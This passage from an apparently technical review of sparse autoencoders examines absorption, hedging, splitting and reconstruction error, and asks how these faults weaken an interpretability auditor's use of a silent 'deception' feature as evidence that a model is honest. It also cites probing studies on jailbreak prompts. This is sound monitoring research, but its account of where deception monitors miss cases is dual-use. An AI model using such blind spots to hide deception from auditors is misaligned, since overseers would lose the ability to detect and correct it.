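### Tied weights and nested dictionaries

Some proposed remedies clearly reduce absorption, so one might reply that it is a defect of current SAEs that better training will remove.

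The simplest fix is to tie the SAE's encoder and decoder weights. Absorption requires the parent's feature to have the encoder row u − v but the decoder direction u, and tied weights force the two directions to be the same. In toy models, tying the weights removes absorption even when ten concepts share nine dimensions, though reconstruction is then no longer perfect. Success with ten artificial concepts is weak evidence about a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used tied weights before absorption was identified as a problem, partly because the direction that detects a feature was expected to be close to the one that defines it.

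Matryoshka SAEs arrange their features in nested groups, such as the first 128 and the first 512. Training requires each group to reconstruct the activation on its own. If a parent feature in the smallest group stayed silent whenever a child feature outside that group fired, the smallest group's reconstruction would get worse, so training discourages such gaps.

Martin-Linares and Ling's *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites benchmark results on Gemma 2 2B in which Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less absorption than other designs. Their variant improved the absorption scores further by retraining the SAE several times and keeping a core of 197 features that were consistently useful across runs. They still conclude that Matryoshka training does not fully resolve the faults of SAEs.

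### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but they are prone to a related fault, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. The paper points out that the smallest nested group is in effect a very narrow dictionary. If an SAE has room for only one of two correlated concepts, training mixes some of the other concept into the one feature, because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a smaller squared error than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other.

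In their toy model, a single feature had to cover both a parent that occurred 25% of the time and a child that accompanied it in a fifth of those cases. The feature pointed mainly in the parent's direction, but it was also about a quarter as similar to the child's. The encoder and decoder both showed this mixing, so tying their weights doesn't prevent it. Raising the sparsity penalty didn't remove it either.

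Hedging can cause misses when two concepts tend to exclude each other. In that version of the toy model, the feature for one concept acquired a negative component of the other, so its score drops when both are present. For example, if a narrow dictionary's training text rarely combines deception with patient, helpful explanation, its "deception" feature might contain a negative component of helpfulness. The feature's score on a lie told in a helpful tone could then fall below the cutoff.

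Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging in SAE dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536. All of them showed some hedging, and it was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below. Narrowing a dictionary to avoid absorption will therefore increase hedging.

Absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent's encoder, while hedging adds some. The researchers therefore tried to make the two faults cancel by adjusting how much each nested group counts in training. This worked nearly perfectly in a toy model with one parent and three children. On Gemma 2 2B it improved several benchmark scores, but both faults remained, and the best balance may differ for each feature.

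### Penalties across tokens, and features with several dimensions

Jin and colleagues attribute absorption to the usual practice of applying sparsity rules to one token at a time. To fix this, they add a penalty computed over a whole batch of tokens. For each feature, the penalty takes the square root of the sum of the squared activations across the batch, then adds up the results for pairs of features that point in similar directions.

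The toy frequencies show why this helps. Take 100 samples with the parent in 25 of them and the child in 5 of those 25:

| | Separate features | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 25 + 5 = 30 | 20 + 5√2 ≈ 27.1 |
| Square-root penalty over the batch | √25 + √5 ≈ 7.2 | √20 + √10 ≈ 7.6 |

Unlike the L1 penalty, which favors absorption, the batch penalty favors separate features. In tests, the method reduced absorption without worsening reconstruction. Its mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that Jin and colleagues found in 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked. They describe the rest as marginal cases in which neither feature carries a strong signal.

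*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) makes a more radical change by replacing each feature's single direction with a group of up to six. It limits the number of active groups instead of active directions, so related concepts, such as the months of the year, can share a group without counting more than once toward the limit.

They compared this design with three conventional ones on GPT-2 Small. Full absorption on the first-letter task occurs when all of a letter's main features fall below a threshold while another feature supplies a substantial part of the letter's representation. Its rate was 8.7% with this design and 21.4% with the best conventional SAE. A broader measure, which includes partial absorption and covers ten families of concepts such as weekdays, countries and animals, averaged 23.9% against 46.4%. On Mistral-7B,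 full first-letter absorption fell from 17.0% to 4.4%. However, reconstruction was slightly worse, and written explanations of the groups predicted their activity less well than explanations of ordinary features did.

These are large improvements, but the 8.7% rate is an average and has the same weakness as the 80% sensitivity in the toy model. It could come from a small gap in every context or from a few contexts in which the feature never fires when it should. Matryoshka SAEs also look less dependable in this comparison, because they had the least absorption of the three conventional designs on the concept families but not on first letters.

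In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about SAEs trained on images. They tested designs that impose a hierarchy on the features and found that absorption systematically damaged it. Sometimes the parent's feature switched off completely, and sometimes it fired more weakly the more strongly a child's feature fired. A metric that counts only exact zeros would miss the partial weakening, but an auditor who flags only features above a threshold might miss the parent's feature in either case.

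### A boundary for a different kind of absorption

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for when absorption is optimal, but they use the word to mean nearly the opposite. In their usage, the specific features disappear and one general direction represents the whole family, so a dictionary has a "fruit" feature but no separate features for apples, bananas and pears. They note that this differs from what Chanin and colleagues measured.

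In their model, each child consists of the parent's direction plus a part of its own with size α, and k children are present at once. Here λ is a fixed price for each active feature, however strongly it fires. Separate features for the children reconstruct the activation exactly and cost λk. A single parent feature costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The single feature is cheaper when λ is above

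λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five. In synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings. SAEs trained with the TopK rule came close to the prediction in 12 of 16.

The silence of a general "deception" feature would be better evidence of honesty if the dictionary were above this boundary for kinds of deception. Such a dictionary would lack a "bluffing" feature, and its general feature would fire on bluffs as well as other kinds of deception. But the formula gives little reason to expect this, because most passages about deception probably involve one kind at a time. When only one child is present, k − 1 is zero, and no finite sparsity penalty favors the single parent feature.

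## Splitting: concepts spread over several context-specific features

If every kind of deception in the training text had its own feature, and each of those features also represented the general direction in its own context, the general "deception" feature would never activate. The dictionary would then contain several narrow deception features and no broad one, which researchers call splitting. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes splitting, which distributes a concept across several features, from absorption, which makes the concept's own feature silent in some of the contexts where the concept applies.

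After a split, one or another of the resulting features may still fire in nearly every case of the concept. But if an auditor watches only one of them, its silence is weak evidence of honesty, even if that feature works perfectly in its own context.

### From one feature to several

Bricken and colleagues described splitting in 2023. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount the best-known example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three features, one that fired on letters in base64, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes plain text.

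Chanin and colleagues found a simpler case while studying first letters in Gemma 2 2B. In one dictionary at layer 0, feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 on those that start with a capital "L". Neither is faulty, but someone who took feature 7657 for the "starts with L" feature would conclude from its silence on "lion" that the word starts with another letter.

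To detect splits, they used k-sparse probing, which tests how well k features together can identify a concept:

1. Train a linear probe on all the features in the dictionary, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights toward zero.
2. Keep the k features with the largest weights, and train an ordinary probe on those alone.
3. Repeat with k + 1 features and compare the F1 scores.

Chanin and colleagues count the extra feature as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. Adding a second feature raises the score sharply for "L" but hardly changes it for "N", where one feature does almost as well as two. They chose the threshold after inspecting cases like "L", where the increase was between 0.05 and 0.1. They found more splits in sparser dictionaries.

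Because of the threshold, the test misses very fine splits. If a set of features covers a share r of the cases and never fires wrongly, its F1 score is 2r/(1 + r). A set that already covers half the cases needs a new feature covering about 3.5% of them to raise its score by 0.03. If a concept were split evenly among a hundred features, adding any one of them would raise the score by less than the threshold, and the test would not detect the split. The test also needs labeled examples of the concept, which are scarce for deception.

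### Why a wide dictionary may have no general feature

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives a formal definition. Treat each feature as the set of inputs on which it fires. A broad feature θ splits into θ₁, ..., θᵣ if

θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ ... ∪ θᵣ, with θⱼ ∩ θₗ ≈ ∅ for j ≠ l

So the narrow features jointly cover what the broad one covered, and they barely overlap, as one would expect from a sparsity penalty.

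In the toy model of absorption, the parent's feature survived only because the parent sometimes occurred alone. If every instance of the parent belongs to a child with its own merged feature, the parent's feature never fires and the dictionary doesn't need it. Martin-Linares and Ling give the example of punctuation, which may fragment into features for commas, periods and question marks. That would leave no feature for punctuation in general, although that may be the category the model uses.

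A concept can also lose its own feature when a dictionary represents it only in combination with other concepts. Leask and colleagues imagine a model that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each color and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one per combination, and use only one. The larger dictionary has no feature for "blue", so an auditor looking for blue things would have to watch three features, one for each blue shape.

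Dorrell (2026) argues in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the training objective forces splitting on any hierarchy. The paper derives a condition that every pair of features must satisfy at an optimum of the loss with an L1 penalty. The condition compares the angle between the two features with the range of values that one takes while the other is off. In a hierarchy, the child is always off when the parent is off, so that range is a single point, and the condition can hold only if both features have the same direction. A dictionary with intact features for both "deception" and "political deception" would therefore not be optimal. Dorrell concludes that splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies. By the same reasoning, the absence of a general "deception" feature is hardly evidence that the model has no general concept of deception.

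A wide dictionary could have features for deception in news, in politics and between friends, but none for deception in general. The labels that DeLeeuw and colleagues checked in Gemma Scope, such as "misinformation in news contexts", would fit this pattern, but labels alone can't show that splitting produced these features.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more hopeful in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, larger dictionaries recover more and more of them, starting with the most common. Parent features lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features. In three hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and species), recovery at every level was best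 at one of the two largest dictionary sizes, and some parent features disappeared and then returned.

This seems to contradict Dorrell, but the two proofs use different objectives. An L1 penalty applies to all activity, so merging parent and child always reduces it. Peng and colleagues instead cap the number of active features at the number the model itself needs. Below that cap, an extra active feature adds no penalty, and keeping parent and child separate can be the better use of a limited dictionary. Their result depends on setting the cap suitably, which is hard when nobody knows the true number. It is also unclear whether a parent as abstract as deception would return the way "Europe" or "mammal" might.

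### Five features for one concept

Suppose a dictionary has five features for different kinds of deception. Each fires in a separate 15% of deceiving transcripts, and each fires in 1% of honest ones, independently of the others. An auditor who watches one of them and sees silence has a likelihood ratio of

(1 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.86

If all five are silent, the ratio is

(1 − 0.75) / 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.26

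With a prior of 10%, as before, the results are:

| Features watched | Deceptions missed | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of deception after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 0.86 | 8.7% |
| 2 | 70% | 0.71 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 55% | 0.57 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 40% | 0.42 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 25% | 0.26 | 2.8% |

The auditor loses almost nothing by watching more of the features. The ratio is 15 when one feature fires alone on the auditor's list, and still about 15 when at least one of the five fires.

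Split features together miss far fewer deceptions than ten features that all miss the same ones. They also miss fewer than independent features would. Five independent features that each caught 15% of deceptions would together miss 44%, because some of their catches would coincide. Split features catch different deceptions, so their catch rates add up.

Because of the quarter of cases that all five features miss, the ratio is 0.26, which is only weak evidence by the medical convention. A sixth feature of the same quality would lower it to 0.11, just short of strong evidence. As with absorption, the missed cases may all come from one context, such as one that was rare in the SAE's training text. In that context, even the silence of all five features would be no evidence of honesty.

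### Different dictionaries for the same model

The auditor in this example knows which five features to watch. That list applies to only one dictionary, because another dictionary for the same model may divide the concept differently.

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find "canonical units", a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and also used two from Gemma Scope. They then inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. Some features reduced the reconstruction error, so they carried information the smaller SAE lacked. Others increased the error because they duplicated existing features, so they had to replace those features instead. In the 1,536-feature SAE, 657 features had no close match in the 768-feature SAE.

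Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large dictionary to see whether they had parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for science, famous people, Germany and words that start with "E", among others. The second SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is rough. Still, it suggests that wide dictionaries contain many combinations of simpler concepts. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width is right for every purpose and recommend trying several. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

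The features an SAE learns depend on its random seed, which sets the starting weights, as well as on its width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared in dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% in dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run.

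Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary fired on fragments of longer words. An auditor using only that dictionary might never learn that the model distinguishes such citations.

Later work suggests the problem is smaller, at least for the features that contribute most to reconstruction. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly all runs and 10% in almost none. The unstable features contributed little, and removing them damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.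 The dictionaries were half as wide as the Pythia ones, and the team compared only decoder directions, which may account for part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs cover much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differ. Each run seems to divide the information in that region differently. If deception were represented there, it might have a clean feature in one run and be spread over several mixed features in another.

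It is unclear whether a "deception" feature would be stable. Unstable features fire less often, and splitting a feature produces features that each fire less often, so the split features might be unstable. But descriptions of unstable features mostly mention surface patterns such as substrings and punctuation, and a feature for lies in politics would not track a surface pattern.

An auditor also can't judge this from how well an SAE reconstructs activations. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features matched it under a strict criterion, compared with 29% with 50 million tokens.

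Two auditors could therefore examine the same lie with equally good dictionaries and get opposite readings. The model's activations would be identical, so one feature's silence would be due to its dictionary. The auditors should not treat the readings as canceling out. If both features have the rates used earlier (s = 0.4 and f = 0.02) and err independently, one firing and one silence give a combined ratio of 20 × 0.61, or about 12, which raises the probability of deception from 10% to 58%.

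Agreement between dictionaries is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Two Gemma Scope dictionaries may therefore share gaps that training from a different seed would have exposed.

### When watching the whole family is enough

One can reply that splitting is not a fault. A map of countries and a map of provinces are both accurate, and an auditor who wants the country can add up its provinces. Chanin and colleagues take a similar view of "L" and "l", noting that the two features are easy to identify and that which version is more useful depends on the task. On this view, the error lies in treating one feature as the whole concept, and an auditor can correct it by monitoring all the features the concept splits into.

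The reply is right about "L", where anyone can list both members of the family and check that they cover every case. For deception, the first difficulty is finding the members. Searching for features that fire together with a known "deception" feature won't work, because split features rarely fire on the same input. Searching by direction is more promising. In the toy model, a merged feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the parent's direction, so an auditor could take a general "deception" feature from a narrow dictionary and look for similar directions in a wide one. Leask and colleagues grouped related GPT-2 features this way, using a cutoff of 0.7. But if the child's own component is twice as strong as the parent's, the similarity drops to 0.45 and the search misses the feature. A lower cutoff would include more unrelated features.

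A family of features can also be too large for its silence to be strong evidence. Suppose the same 75% of deceptions were divided among 75 features, each covering 1% of deceptions and still firing in 1% of honest transcripts. At least one would fire in 53% of honest transcripts, and the silence of all 75 would have a likelihood ratio of 0.53, twice that of the family of five. The family approach works for fine splits only if each feature's false-positive rate falls along with its coverage.

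An auditor with enough labeled lies can train a probe on all the SAE features at once instead of searching for the relevant ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* did this for Gemma-2-27B and found that on most datasets, probes on SAE features detected deception about as well as probes on the raw activations, or slightly worse. This suggests that the features together preserved much of the signal, regardless of how any single labeled feature behaved. But it also weakens the case for using an SAE, since the same labeled lies could train a probe on the raw activations, which doesn't depend on how the SAE divided the concept.

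## Missing features and reconstruction error

A dictionary that absorbs or splits a concept still contains it somewhere, but a dictionary may also leave a concept out entirely. Watching more features doesn't help then, because none of them fires for the missing concept. In that case, the third premise, that the dictionary has a feature for the model's representation, is false.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

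Any activation a is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction â and the reconstruction error ε:

a = â + ε

The active features add up to the reconstruction â and contribute nothing to the error ε. But the model computes with the full activation a, so its later layers can use whatever is in ε.

Suppose deceiving adds a vector v to the activation. If v is too weak to change any feature's activation, the reconstruction â stays the same and all of v goes into the error ε. Every feature then gives the same reading whether or not the model is deceiving, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.

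This can happen even if the dictionary's directions cover the whole space. Let v have length 1, with a component of 0.1 along each of 100 perpendicular feature directions. If the sparsity penalty's cutoff, λ/2, is 0.2, all 100 features should stay off. A linear probe that adds up the 100 components with equal weights would recover v's full length. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves related results for dictionaries with perpendicular directions. The L1 penalty only slightly weakens a signal along one direction. But if random variation spreads evenly over k directions, a TopK code with K active features captures at most about (K log k)/k of that variation, a share that approaches zero as k grows.

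If 20% of deceptions leave a trace only in the reconstruction error ε, no set of features can detect more than 80% of deceptions. If the prior probability of deception is 10%, then finding every relevant feature silent can't lower that probability below about 2.2%.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, leaving up to 35% in the reconstruction error ε. The share of variance explained is a poor guide to which concepts are missing. A concept that accounts for 5% of the variance on one token in a million adds almost nothing to the average, so an SAE could explain 99% of the variance and still omit that concept.

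### Why rare concepts may get no feature

The training loss also explains why a dictionary tends to omit rare concepts. Let c be the unexplained component along a possible new feature's direction. At its best strength, the feature lowers the loss on that token by (c − λ/2)². If the concept occurs on a share p of tokens, the average gain is

p(c − λ/2)²

A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training favors those with the largest gains. Ignoring λ, a concept with c = 3 on one token in ten million gives a slightly smaller gain than one with c = 1 on one token in a million.

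Templeton and colleagues found no matching features for some concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet knew. They gave the model a prompt that named a concept, took the five most active features on the last token, and had a person judge whether any of the features' automated descriptions specifically matched the concept. The model could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary, with about 34 million features, had matching features for only about 60% of them.

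"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of having a feature if it occurred slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the number of live features in the dictionary. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live features to have an even chance of including a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, because about 65% of its features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

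Templeton and colleagues add that a concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction â. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. An auditor who searched the labels for "New York City" would find nothing, even though the dictionary had captured the information.

More recent tests on artificial data suggest that the omissions can be severe. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, using some directions thousands of times as often as others. They gave four types of SAE the right number of features and the right sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all among the most frequent. The fourth,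 which used the TopK rule, recovered 43%. The directions were independent and had no hierarchy, so these percentages may not carry over to a language model. The results do show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the directions that make them up.

Deception is a common subject in ordinary text, so a large dictionary will probably have features for it. But ordinary text may contain hardly any examples of a model deceiving its user. A dictionary could then have a feature labeled "deception" and none for the state the auditor cares about. Training an SAE on a model's conversations may help, but only if those conversations include such deception.

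### The "dark matter" of SAEs

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked whether ε is random noise or has structure. They used about 247,000 activations and SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map to predict ε from a, then tested it on held-out activations. If ε contained a concept missing from the dictionary, such a map could extract it.

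The maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and the paper's summary gives about half as the typical figure. Linear probes predicted the size of the error even better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Large and small SAEs also had their largest errors on the same tokens. Two dictionaries of different widths may therefore both miss a state because both reconstruct the same passage badly, so silence in both is weaker evidence that the model lacks the state than it appears to be.

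Wider dictionaries reduced the linearly predictable part of the error, as expected if they were learning missing features. Among dictionaries with the same sparsity but very different widths, the rest of the error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and fell somewhat in some other layers. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated the trends to very large widths, some of the linearly predictable error also remained.

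It is unclear what the nonlinear part contains. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. They conclude that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer concepts that a larger dictionary would learn. The published version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes that some of the error is "introduced error". If the SAE creates this error, the error doesn't contain a hidden mental state.

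### Whether the model uses what is in the error

If ε were harmless noise, replacing a with â should disturb the model about as much as adding a random vector of the same length as ε. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gurnee that the replacement harms the model's predictions more than the random vector does, which seemed to show that SAEs discard something especially important.

Later researchers compared SAE errors with vectors along the difference between two real activations, rather than vectors in random directions, and the extra damage disappeared. A random vector may do little damage because it mostly misses the directions that affect the model's output. SAE errors therefore don't seem unusually harmful, but they still do about as much damage as a realistic change in the activation.

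*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes another sign that the error matters. Marks and colleagues used SAE features to trace how a small language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, treating the error as an additional component. About 100 features explained most of the behavior, but removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. Even in a simple grammatical task, the interpretable features depended on the uninterpreted error.

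Engels and colleagues tried to shrink the error by replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best features on each token. This lowered total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Even a smaller error may not make a dictionary much more useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which draws on tests of SAE features as classifiers, cautions that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

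A more radical alternative is to decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) did this for a language model with about 67 million parameters, splitting about 28 million of them into 38,912 simple components. For each input, the method marks most components as unimportant, and removing any combination of these should have little effect on the output. But a deliberate search found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically. An auditor using this method therefore could not assume that a component marked unimportant had no influence on the answer.

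### Separating a gap in the dictionary from a gap in the model

When a "deception" feature is silent, an auditor can test whether the information is missing from the model or only from the dictionary. The test is to train a linear probe on the raw activations with labeled examples, and another on the reconstructions. If w is the first probe's direction, its score divides exactly into two parts:

w · a = w · â + w · ε

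The first part is a weighted sum of feature activations (plus a constant), and the second is what the dictionary fails to capture. Comparing the two probes gives three main outcomes:

| Probe on a | Probe on â | Where the information probably is |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | In the dictionary, though perhaps not in the feature the auditor watched |
| Succeeds | Fails | In the reconstruction error |
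| Fails | Fails | Absent at this layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't read |

Chess is a good test of this comparison because the true state of the board is known. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on a model trained to continue transcripts of chess games. Linear probes on the model's activations scored 0.98 out of 1 at identifying properties of the board. Single SAE features scored 0.48, while sets of high-precision features reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85. The model's activations contained the information, and the SAE's features captured much of it, but an auditor watching one feature per property would often have missed it.

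The same experiment has examples of the third outcome. The probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of 15 concepts from chess strategy, and the dictionaries did worst on those concepts too. Part of the dictionaries' weakness there may come from how the model represents strategy.

### Comparisons on language models

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five conventional methods, including logistic regression on raw activations. For each task, they selected the method that performed best on a validation set, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

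With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes scored best on the validation set for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them among the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also brought no average benefit when examples were scarce, one class was rare or many labels were wrong. When the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

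In one of those failures, a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations of those sentences, its AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not fire at all on the French phrase.

A single feature did beat the alternatives on one dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. About a quarter of the labels were wrong, judging by a majority vote of three language models. On the mislabeled sentences, a feature that fired on ungrammatical text was more accurate than a probe on 128 features, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on raw activations. This is probably because the SAE had learned the feature without seeing the faulty labels. That could be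 an advantage in detecting deception, since it is often hard to say which answers are deceptive.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied harmful intent in users' prompts, which is closer to a mental state. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks. A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of about 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts.

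Smith and colleagues also trained probes on â. On prompts like those in training, replacing a with â lowered AUC by less than 0.003. On the new prompts, AUC fell by 0.048, so the chance of ranking a harmful prompt below a harmless one rose from about 0.1% to about 5%. Retraining the SAE on conversations only reduced this drop to 0.039. It seems that ε held information that mattered mainly in unfamiliar cases, where an auditor is most likely to need it. An auditor who validated a dictionary only on familiar prompts would have seen almost no drop in AUC.

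The team had used SAE features to find and remove misleading patterns in the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. Even so, the results contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

Marks, who worked on the grammar study, objected that little can be learned about SAEs from such comparisons, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalize better than ordinary ones. Neel Nanda, from the DeepMind team, replied that the size of the gap suggests the SAEs lack the right concepts, either because the SAEs are poor or because harmful intent is not a basic concept for the model. Marks has a point about what the experiment shows about SAEs in general, but if either of Nanda's explanations is right, a silent "harmful intent" feature would be weak evidence that a prompt was harmless.

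SAE features did better in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), an OpenAI study that tested probes on GPT-4o for harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Tillman and Mossing took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text and trained a probe on about 1,000 features. With enough examples, these probes generally outperformed probes on the raw activation at the last token. For harassment, ten features were enough for a competitive result. The exception was sentiment, where most of the signal seemed to be at the last token and taking the maximum over the whole text added noise.

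Pooling may account for much of this success. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling features over all tokens raised the share of tasks SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also let the raw-activation probes learn which tokens to attend to. Tillman and Mossing also found that their SAE probes generalized worse than raw-activation probes in two of four tests on a different language or format.

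Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues in *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* that most evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they used clean labels and test data similar to their training data. That is a fair criticism of many benchmarks, but Kantamneni and colleagues tested noisy labels and unfamiliar data, and Smith and colleagues tested unfamiliar prompts.

### Readable information and used information

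A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the model has formed the concept or uses it. In the chess experiment, a probe on a randomly initialized network, which had learned nothing about chess, scored 0.89 at predicting whether a player could still castle. The probe could succeed because castling rights correlate with the move number and the notation of the transcript, which the activations preserved. Similarly, a probe for deception might respond to a topic that often involves lies rather than to deception itself.

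A probe that relies on a correlate of deception, such as the topic, may be acceptable to an auditor who only wants to detect deception, as long as the correlation holds in new cases. This reliance matters more when the auditor wants to know why a feature was silent. If the probe detects only the topic, its success doesn't show that the dictionary missed a representation of deceit, because the model may not have had one.

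Removing the probe's direction from ε alone, while leaving â intact, can help to settle this. If the model's answer changes more than it does after other realistic changes of the same size, the model was using information that the dictionary had failed to capture. A negative result would be less informative, because a probe can find a direction that predicts a concept without finding the one the model uses. In the discussion where Marks raised his objections, another researcher reported that directions from linear probes classified well but were no use for steering or ablation, and that the difference between the average activations of the two classes worked better for steering.

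## How often features miss what their labels describe

Absorption, splitting and gaps in the dictionary can each make a feature miss its concept. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to collect true cases of the concept and count how many make the feature fire. The result depends heavily on what they accept as a true case.

A feature labeled "deception and betrayal" might have example excerpts that all come from novels. Its sensitivity could mean how often it fires on passages like those excerpts, on any passage about deception or betrayal, or when the model itself is deceiving someone. It could score 90% on the first measure, 20% on the second and zero on the third. Calculating the likelihood ratio requires the third figure, which is the hardest to measure.

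### Texts that resemble a feature's own examples

Tian and colleagues measured the sensitivity of thousands of features. For each feature, they showed its fifteen excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini, asked for ten new texts with the same properties, and ran those texts through the model under study. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that make it fire. The method doesn't use labels, so a bad label can't lower the result.

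Average sensitivity was high across 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. It was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Wider dictionaries also had lower sensitivity in all seven SAE designs tested on smaller dictionaries, including the Matryoshka design. One would expect this if absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow.

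Some features can be poor even when the average is good. In one dictionary with a million features, 1,347 of the features tested had descriptions that predicted their activity very well (an interpretability score of at least 0.9). Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Interpretability and sensitivity were only weakly correlated (0.24), so an auditor can't assume that a feature with a clear meaning is also sensitive.

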